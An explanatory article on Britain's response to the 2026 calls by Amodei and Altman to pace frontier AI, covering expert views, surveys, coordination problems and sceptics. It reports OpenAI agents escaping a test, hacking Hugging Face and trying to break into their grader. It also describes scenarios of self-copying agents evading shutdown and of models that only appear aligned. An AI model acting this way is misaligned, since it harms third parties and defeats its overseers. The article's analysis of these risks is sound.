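# Britain's response to the September 2026 calls to slow AI, and the King's meetings with AI leaders

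## What Amodei and Altman asked for, and where Britain stood

In September 2026 the heads of two leading American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, said publicly that development of the most capable AI should slow down. In Britain, experts responded in the press, critics called the warnings misleading, and ministers set out the government's position. King Charles III met AI leaders on 17 September at Dumfries House, the Ayrshire headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. The Ditchley Foundation, an independent British charity, had organised the meeting. After further talks, it published the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles on AI, on 4 December.

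Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, which a few companies build. A slowdown is a deliberate, coordinated reduction in how fast they develop those models. Amodei and Altman used the word "pacing", and neither proposed a full stop. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. A person can take one of these risks seriously and doubt the other.

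### The week of 8 September

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and announced it on the social platform X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability.) In a second post, Coxon added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives use milder words with the press.

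The announcement had passed 115 million views by the next day, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that stake is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though not that he was right. It also makes it unlikely that he was talking up the danger to advertise the company's products, as sceptics often suspect AI companies of doing.

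Others in the industry shared Coxon's view. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for the means to pace development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By 11 September Altman had told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). He said this before Amodei published the essay that set off the wider debate.

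In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind "over the last few months". One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Left alone, he wrote, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

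The other reason was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and they tried to break into the software grading them. OpenAI said the system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). The same report noted that some researchers disliked the word "rogue" for software pursuing a goal that humans had set.

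Amodei conceded that the damage was minimal. But he feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with the same faulty aims and much greater ability might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This forecast assumes that ability will keep growing at its recent rate and that the faults will not shrink as it grows. Anyone who doubts either assumption has reason to doubt the timetable. Amodei's case for more safety work could still hold, since he counted similar but milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

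He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown when campaigners proposed a pause in 2023. He saw no good use for the time, because the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that researchers can learn plenty from current models. If companies spent an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) before AI reached "critical levels of capability", he said, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

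### What the two men proposed

Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which was for each frontier company to give independent evaluators continuing access of the kind its own employees have. These evaluators are outside specialists who test a company's models and inspect its safety practices; Amodei named METR, an American research organisation, as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found.

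The right to publish matters because an evaluator without it can complain only to the company. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any promise about pace. A company that slows down while its rivals secretly carry on loses its position and achieves little, so each company needs a way to know what the others are doing.

The next step was for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking American competition law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver. In Constantin's account, governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for much more on the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quoted her call for a national law that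 would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones.

In the last and hardest part of the plan, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", taking into account how hard it would be to verify compliance. China matters most among these governments. Amodei named it when he returned to the plan in November, and paired cooperation on safety with "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad. Heck had also called in September for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China. Asking a government to cooperate on safety is in tension with denying it the hardware to compete, although the United States did combine arms control with export restrictions during the Cold War.

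Altman replied within hours in a post that Wheatley (2026) printed in full in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. It began, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman said the subject had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks". He called Anthropic's promise on evaluators "a great idea", said that OpenAI would match it, and promised more soon. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, posted "Dario is right."

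OpenAI's only specific commitment in the post was to evaluators. In a longer statement on Sunday 13 September, Altman wrote, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," as quoted by Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He accepted that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could, but thought it worthwhile, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He said that OpenAI's staff already write a safety case, an explicit argument that a training run is safe to carry out, before each large run that the company expects to raise a model's abilities substantially.

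Altman's emphasis differed from Amodei's on two points. He saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting. He also warned of a second danger besides humanity losing control to AI, that a single person, company or country might use a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else. He said OpenAI would most clearly need governments' help with the international part of the plan, which is also where a country like Britain could most obviously have a role.

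Both companies had gone further by the time the Dumfries House Principles appeared. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic would postpone the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain in September.

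### Who objected abroad

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, rejected the idea of slowing down outright. He appeared at the same San Francisco conference as Amodei on 15 September, and his advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang, who would also put his views to the King, has an obvious commercial interest in fast development. Amodei and Altman do too, which makes their position more surprising than his.

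Some critics did not find this surprising. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI (models that anyone may download and adapt) and concentrating power in Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for possible stock-market listings at the time, which made them look less disinterested. The charge is weak against the evaluators, who impose a burden on Anthropic first and shut nobody out of the market. It is stronger against common standards and speed limits, because the leading companies would help to write them and newcomers would have to follow them.

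President Donald Trump also opposed a slowdown. His administration had long described AI as a race that America had to win against China, and on that view a unilateral delay would give up ground. Amodei replied that the United States need not lose its lead if the pacing was coordinated. The White House adopted some related ideas during the autumn. According to Amodei in November, it had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and an accord it sponsored recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

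Some people in China also objected. Whatever their other motives, the proposals gave them some reason to, because an American executive was promising his own country that a slowdown would preserve its advantage while his company lobbied to keep the best chips out of China.

### Britain's position

Britain has no leading frontier AI company without an American owner. Google DeepMind comes closest. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind builds the Gemini models and is still based in London, but its parent company is in California. Britain also has strong university departments, and American companies employ many researchers in London. A British law could apply to people who work in Britain and models sold there, but not to a training run in a Texas data centre.

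Britain does have a public body with several years' experience of examining frontier models, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and research the risks that more capable systems may bring. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers changed the name in February 2025 to stress national security. It is not a regulator, and Sunak's government gave it no legal power to demand access to a model or forbid a release, so it has relied on agreements with the companies. Its work overlaps with what Amodei wanted from independent evaluators, but he had in mind people who are based inside a company day to day and watch training as it happens, which is closer inspection than testing a model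 the company hands over.

Britain had also brought the necessary governments together before, when Sunak held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Leading companies agreed there to let governments test new models before release, but their record on that commitment has been mixed. The summit was a useful precedent for the last of Amodei's steps, although it is far easier for a government to sign a declaration about risk than to accept a limit on its own AI programme.

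By September 2026 Sunak had long since left office, and the prime minister was Andy Burnham, a Labour politician and former mayor of Greater Manchester. Louise Haigh was First Secretary of State, a title given to a senior member of the cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, was in charge of AI policy.

As a constitutional monarch, the King has no authority over AI policy or any company, and by convention he keeps out of political disputes. He had shown an interest in AI before, in a video message to the Bletchley summit that compared its arrival to the discovery of electricity. He can offer convening power, which is the ability to bring senior people together because of who is inviting them.

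## What experts told the British press, and the case for slowing down

British journalists began collecting experts' views within a day of Coxon's resignation. On 9 September the London business newspaper City AM quoted Coxon and two Anthropic employees in *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. The employees were Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, and Samuel Marks, who works on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the risk from current models was low but worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement". Marks, speaking personally, said that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that systems able to do so might emerge within a few years. Coxon told the BBC that without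 a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future".

All three have first-hand knowledge of the technology. They also all work or have worked for the same company, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety. A company like that attracts people who already worry about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected people would be.

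### Experts in the press

On Monday 14 September the technology site TechRadar, which belongs to the British publisher Future, ran a feature called *Pacing The Frontier*. The journalist Benedict Collins asked experts why American AI companies were calling for a slower pace and why China was describing the calls as a Cold War tactic.

John Strand, who owns the American company Black Hills Information Security, replied that until that weekend he had been inclined to think the calls "purely performative". He had since decided that it almost did not matter whether they were, because the United States and China both had enormous incentives to keep going. He compared the moment to 1950, when the physicist Leo Szilard described a cobalt bomb that might make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Szilard wanted to show where nuclear weapons could lead, not to have one built. The nuclear powers eventually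 began discussing limits, and Strand thought AI was heading for a similar point. Ryan McCurdy, a vice-president at the software company Liquibase, also replied, conceding that a slowdown might give AI companies more time.

Both men are executives at companies that neither build frontier models nor specialise in alignment. Strand's work gives him some authority on whether AI agents could hijack computers on the scale Amodei feared, but Collins asked him mostly about relations between great powers, a subject on which he is an intelligent outsider.

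*How AI could change the world* (2026), a feature in the autumn issue of *The World Today*, the magazine of the London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, asked six experts how governments should regulate AI, whether large job losses are inevitable, whether other countries should try to compete with the United States and China, and what people most misunderstand about the technology. None of the questions was about how fast AI should develop. The artwork is dated 9 September, three days before Amodei published his essay, so the experts had probably answered before they could read it, although an editor could have changed the text after the artwork was finished. Their answers should therefore not be counted as replies to Amodei, for or against.

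The same issue has an interview with Sebastian Mallaby, a British journalist who had recently written a book about Google DeepMind. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), he argued that regulation was urgent, that Europe would have to follow America's lead on it, and that there was a way to talk to China about safety. Wanting early regulation is different from wanting a slowdown, because a law that made companies test their models might delay only the unsafe ones. If Mallaby is right about Europe, Britain has little to gain by legislating before Washington does.

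After the essay appeared, Maddox (2026) asked colleagues at the institute, in the podcast *Artificial Intelligence, Real Fears*, whether it was time to slow down. Krasodomski (2026), also at the institute, argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that Anthropic's warning should be taken seriously, but not used as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

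None of these features can show what experts in general believe. An editor choosing a panel looks for people who are well known, available at short notice and likely to disagree in quotable sentences. If four out of six are worried, another editor with different contacts might have found only two. For a probability sample, by contrast, a researcher starts with a list of the whole group and gives everyone on it a known chance of selection.

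Even then, six people are too few to show what share of experts favour a slowdown, so the value of such a panel lies in the reasons its members give. If Chatham House had chosen its six at random from all the world's AI experts, and three had favoured a slowdown, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12% to about 88%, which rules out almost nothing. A random sample of 4,000 would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way.

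Asking well-known experts for a probability is no better. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed some of their estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Amodei has said 10% to 25%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, the British-born computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, put it at 10% to 20%. Hinton also warned against taking such numbers seriously, presumably including his own, saying that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling".

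### What surveys found

The largest survey of AI researchers is British. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers. They suspected that a few powerful voices were dominating public debate, and wanted to know whether the rest of the field agreed.

In answer to an open-ended survey question, researchers from more than 90 countries described what worried them most about AI. Almost a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, according to the team's account in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Existential risk was not the main worry, and the team answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

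That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence for it. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first. A researcher who wrote "misuse" may also think there is a 10% chance of extinction, but had no particular reason to mention it. Misuse can also be a reason to go more slowly, for instance if models are learning to help with cyberattacks faster than anyone can repair the software being attacked. Few respondents gave details of the misuse they had in mind, so it is hard to know how many were thinking of anything like that.

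The UCL team also asked about speed. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible, 29% supported it, and about three in ten took neither side. This question is closer to the one raised in September 2026, but someone can oppose developing AI "as fast as possible" without wanting companies to coordinate a slowdown. The answers are also old, since Tech Brew published them in April 2025, more than a year before the advances that Amodei said had changed his mind.

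A newer survey suggests that opinion has moved. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published on 7 November, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The size of any change can't be measured against the earlier 40%, because the two surveys asked different questions. The newer result also combines support for slowing, which Amodei and Altman favour, with support for stopping, which both have rejected, so it doesn't show how many respondents agree with them. How well it represents the field also depends on how the surveyors chose whom to ask and on who replied.

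Earlier surveys on extinction had the same problem. AI Impacts, an American research group, has polled researchers three times since 2016, and in the third poll half of the respondents put the probability of extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or more. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking for the probability of an apocalypse encourages people to treat it as a real possibility. One researcher declined AI Impacts' invitation to take part. If researchers who find the question silly don't respond, the results will overstate how worried the field is. The UCL survey could understate that worry, because respondents didn't have to consider extinction unless they raised it themselves. Together, the surveys suggest that many researchers think extinction is possible, but that most worry more about other things.

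A YouGov poll in January 2025, paid for by the British campaign group ControlAI, found that 60% of British adults favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. That poll is nearly two years old, and it asked about a ban, which is more drastic than a slowdown. American pollsters asked about speed itself in the autumn of 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Britons may well feel the same, but Britain has less to lose from a slowdown because it owns none of the leading companies, and that could affect their answers in either direction.

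### The argument for a slowdown

The case for a slowdown does not depend on most experts supporting it. The argument has three steps, and several of the people who have explained parts of it most clearly are British or were addressing a British audience. Not all of them have endorsed a slowdown.

The case for slowing down begins with the claim that AI is becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it. City AM reported Hubinger as saying that Anthropic still has no plan for aligning a superintelligence and may not be on course to find one. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the frontier-company employees who asked in July for the means to pace development wrote that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that progress then "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". One signatory,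 Stephanie Chan, wrote that after a decade in AI, the speed of progress still surprised her every few months, however often she revised her predictions.

One reasonable objection is that if AI can speed up research on making models more capable, it can also speed up research on making them safe, so the gap need not widen. Supporters can reply that safety is harder to check. A more capable model visibly scores higher on a test, but a model that only appears to share its makers' aims may also score well, and researchers who rely on AI to tell the difference are trusting the thing they set out to examine. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that there are not yet even clear frameworks for thinking about how recursive self-improvement is likely to turn out. That should trouble both optimists and pessimists, but it also makes it awkward to start the process now.

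Commercial pressure partly explains why companies carry on regardless. Months before the calls for a slowdown, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, said that companies desperate for customers were under immense pressure to release tools before they fully understood what the tools could do or how they might fail (Sample, 2026, *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, the Guardian). He took the many chatbots with easily bypassed safeguards as evidence that commercial incentives were outweighing caution.

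Money is only part of the reason companies are racing. Marks said that they were also acting on a belief that their rivals might develop or use the technology less safely. Coxon said the same of Anthropic: "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". But every company can reason this way. Each one races because it distrusts the others, and its racing gives them a reason to distrust it. This can happen even if no company is reckless or greedy, which is why supporters of a slowdown think that appeals to any one company's conscience will fail.

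Jack Clark, a British former journalist who co-founded Anthropic, told the BBC's *Newsnight* in June that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. He wanted the industry to be able to slow down, whether or not it chose to.

The last step is about mistakes that nobody can undo. Wooldridge's comparison is with the airship *Hindenburg*, which burned in 1937, killing 36 people and destroying public confidence in airships. People survived to learn from the disaster and travelled by aeroplane instead. Most technologies have become safer through accidents followed by inquiries and new rules. That method fails, and the comparison breaks down, if the first serious AI accident leaves nobody able to hold an inquiry.

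Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described one way humans might lose control of AI. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he imagined "self-sovereign" AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Switching off one machine would not stop them, because copies would be running on others. Ball thought a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

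The case for slowing down doesn't require a precise probability of disaster, but extra time must reduce that probability by enough to justify the wait. During a year's delay, people may die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure. Extinction, unlike a delay, would be permanent. If a year of safety work cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, it would reduce expected deaths by about 80 million, given a world population of about eight billion. If the true risk is close to zero, or if companies do nothing useful with the year, the delay would do more harm than good.

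The strongest objection is that very small probabilities of enormous losses can be made to justify almost anything, so supporters have to show that the danger is more than a story. The science writer Philip Ball thinks it is a story that the industry itself has imposed. Supporters can point to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which was real but did little damage. They have less to say about how a system gets from there to killing everyone. Their case is strong enough to justify a delay if little is lost by waiting, but it weakens as the proposed delay gets longer and the losses from it grow.

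### Whether anyone could coordinate it

Many people who accept all of this still think a slowdown is impossible. Axios reported the US Treasury's answer as "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The Chinese government gave no public sign of wanting to join in either, and its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cited an expert who thought slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

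Anthropic had conceded much of this in June, when it acknowledged that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and that the temptation to carry on in secret would be enormous. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the company said any pause would need the leading companies to take part and a credible way of showing that they had slowed. In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Amodei's commitments in September answer some of that suspicion, but they don't make Chinese data centres easier to inspect.

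Strand told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too". Conitzer's paper briefly analyses this kind of choice, in which a party decides whether to start recursive self-improvement while another party is deciding the same thing. A toy example shows why this belief matters so much. Its numbers, which are not Conitzer's, represent what one company gains from each outcome.

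| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 2 | 1 |

Here the company does best if both slow down, and worst if it slows down alone. Let *p* be the company's estimate of the probability that its rival will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing down is better whenever *p* is above one half. Self-interest is therefore enough reason to slow down if the company is confident enough that its rival will too, and anything that lets it see what the rival is doing helps.

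If the 2 becomes a 4, winning the race alone is the best outcome. Racing is then worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from slowing down, so only a penalty for racing will help, not reassurance. People who think coordination is hopeless usually have this second game in mind. President Trump described it when he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Supporters of a slowdown think the first game is the real one, because there is little to gain from being first to build a system that nobody can control.

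There is some evidence for the first game, at least among companies. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in January that they favoured a slower pace, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Both also doubted that an international agreement was feasible. We would expect this from players who want to slow down but do not trust the others to do so. A player of the second game might say the same things to look good, so their willingness to accept inspection is better evidence than their statements.

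Governments' preferences are harder to determine, but Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, argued in June that they are not fixed. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she called a zero-sum race between America and China "a self-fulfilling prophecy" and recommended the Space Race as a better comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union competed bitterly to reach the Moon, yet in 1967, two years before anyone landed there, both signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons from orbit. Harding was not arguing for a slowdown, but her example shows that rivals can agree on limits while still competing. It is less reassuring about verification, since the treaty did not require either side to slow down.

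The frontier-company employees asked for less than a treaty. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would need. This answers the objection better than insisting that China will cooperate, because it treats the lack of a reliable way to check compliance as a problem to work on. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests beginning with a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and how to deal with them. The survey would probably reveal many contradictions, but also some agreement that neither government knew about.

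Darren Jones, a Labour politician and former chief secretary to the prime minister, wrote on 9 September to Andy Burnham and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. He called for "a new multinational treaty for the safe and regulated development of superintelligence" and asked the government to raise it at the coming G7 and G20 meetings. The choice of meeting matters because only the G20 includes China. Jones noted that people disagreed about whether the warnings were about the end of humanity or were marketing before a stock-market listing, but wrote that "either way, governments must now step in".

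## The British case that extinction warnings mislead

Darren Jones wanted governments to act whether the warnings were sincere or marketing. The science writer Philip Ball, a former editor at *Nature* (not the Dean Ball who works for OpenAI), thinks the warnings are mostly sincere but still mislead people. He gave his reasons in two British magazines in September and October.

### Philip Ball's argument

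In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published two days after Amodei's essay, Ball (2026) accepted that Coxon and Hubinger had spoken in good faith but complained that nobody pressed them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause human extinction, Coxon pointed to the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had been in the news since July. Ball thought the next question should have been "so that's it? That's all you've got?", because he could have made up the same story without any inside knowledge. He added that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%.

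Ball thinks people defer to AI researchers because they confuse building AI with knowing what it will do to the world. Geoffrey Hinton has a Nobel Prize, but his claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. Demis Hassabis has one too, and drug developers react in much the same way to his forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Whether AI could kill everyone depends on biology, weapons, infrastructure and how governments behave in an emergency, and training language models doesn't make anyone an expert on those.

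In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published by *Prospect* in October, Ball blamed the industry for the deference. He argued that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seem to believe it. If the public also accepts that technical progress is unstoppable, the result is what he calls "narrative capture", in which even the industry's critics argue on its terms. He therefore thinks the right reply to Hubinger is to challenge the framing rather than offer a lower number.

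He also objects to reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", because the phrase shifts blame for the company's mistake onto its software. Ball cites the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards and inadvertently left the agents a route to the internet. OpenAI's staff could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention.

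The article in *The New World* claims, more bluntly than its headline, that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Ball does not doubt that AI is capable. At the end of November, after a run of AI results in mathematics, *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (Ball, 2026) still described the thinking behind the technology as a "hair-raising fever dream" copied from science fiction.

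### Other British sceptics

In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, the writer Martin Robbins (2026) argues that elites are obsessed with the apocalypse while most people have bigger problems. He recalls that King Æthelred the Unready met a Viking invasion in 1009 with three days of national fasting and prayer, and that by 1014 the Archbishop of York was preaching that the world was near its end. The example doesn't help his argument much, because the Vikings were real and burned Oxford, and Æthelred's mistake was to choose a useless remedy.

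Others have said for years that fear of extinction is convenient for technology companies. In the *Observer* essay *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*, Malik (2024) accused technology giants of inciting existential fears to evade scrutiny. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at UCL, makes a milder charge, that talk of extinction may act as a smokescreen for present dangers whether or not anyone intends it to. Harkness (2023), writing on the website UnHerd during an earlier round of warnings, agreed that businesses wanted a say in the rules governments wrote, but she thought the fears also reflected much older cultural preoccupations.

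The magazine New Humanist said that fear of extinction was spreading among people in power and becoming a threat to safety and stability. This is a serious point even for people who believe the warnings, because a government convinced that a rival was about to build something lethal might attack first.

### Where the story came from

Ball's claim that the industry imposed the extinction story is the weakest part of his case, and his own *Prospect* essay contains the evidence against it. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014 while at Oxford, and Stephen Hawking, who was at Cambridge. Neither worked for an AI company. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, wrote in 1965 about machines that would design better machines, and saw that people would need to keep them under control. At least some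 of the influence ran from academics to the industry. Altman recommended Bostrom's book on his blog in 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI.

The industry has certainly amplified the story, and Ball could fall back on that. But some of the people now taking it seriously have nothing to sell. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician who had until recently worried more about climate change, explained why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He said he was no expert and did not know how worried he ought to be, but that the stakes were high enough for many people to think hard about it. His example shows that someone outside the industry can come to the question without being captured by anybody's narrative, though it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

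### Whether insiders are worse judges

Ball's argument about expertise is stronger. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent Cold War analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the conflict was going, which made it unclear what "expert" meant. Tetlock later collected thousands of forecasts from such people and found that simple extrapolation did better on average. AI researchers disagree at least as much, with estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranging from almost zero to 99.99%.

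But calling insiders less reliable implies a comparison with other people, which we can now check on some questions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August, five of its twelve predictions had come due. The only correct one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Hinton had been wrong about AI replacing radiologists, Amodei about AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk about AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman about AI agents joining the workforce that year.

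This supports Ball, but five is a tiny sample, and the most publicised predictions are likely to be among the most extreme. A broader comparison points the other way. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had expected much too little. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Benjamin Todd isn't neutral, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, a British charity that encourages people to work on AI safety, but he also marked down his own forecasts.

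Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

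The two records can be reconciled because they treat lateness differently. Todd found that anyone who heard a company leader promise something in six months would have done pretty well to expect it in six to 18. The ledger counts a late event as a miss. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, shows the same pattern. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. They overestimated the speed of progress, but by less than most other people underestimated it. Ball is therefore wrong that insiders are the worse judges of what AI will be able to do.

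### From capability to extinction

None of the forecasts Todd scored was about extinction. *AI 2027* has two endings, in one of which AI wipes out humanity, and good marks for 2025 are very weak evidence of which ending is more likely. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) explains the gap between predicting capabilities and predicting extinction well in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. Someone who argues that dangerous capabilities will arrive by 2030 still needs separate arguments that somebody will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards, and that they will then kill everyone.

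A simplified version of the sum shows how much this matters:

P(extinction) = P(dangerous capability) × P(loss of control, given that capability) × P(extinction, given loss of control)

Suppose Todd's evidence persuades someone to raise the first number from 50% to 90%. If they put the other two at 20% and 10%, the risk of extinction rises from 1% to 1.8%. If they put both at 50%, it rises from 12.5% to 22.5%. A better forecast of capability nearly doubles the risk in both cases, but the large difference between them comes from the last two numbers, and nobody has a track record on either. (These figures are invented.)

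Hinton's mistake about radiologists supports Ball's case better than any count of missed deadlines. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years software would read scans better than they did. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still need radiologists, who do more than read scans and work in institutions that change slowly. He was more wrong about the consequences of the technology than about the technology itself, and a forecast of extinction is mostly about consequences.

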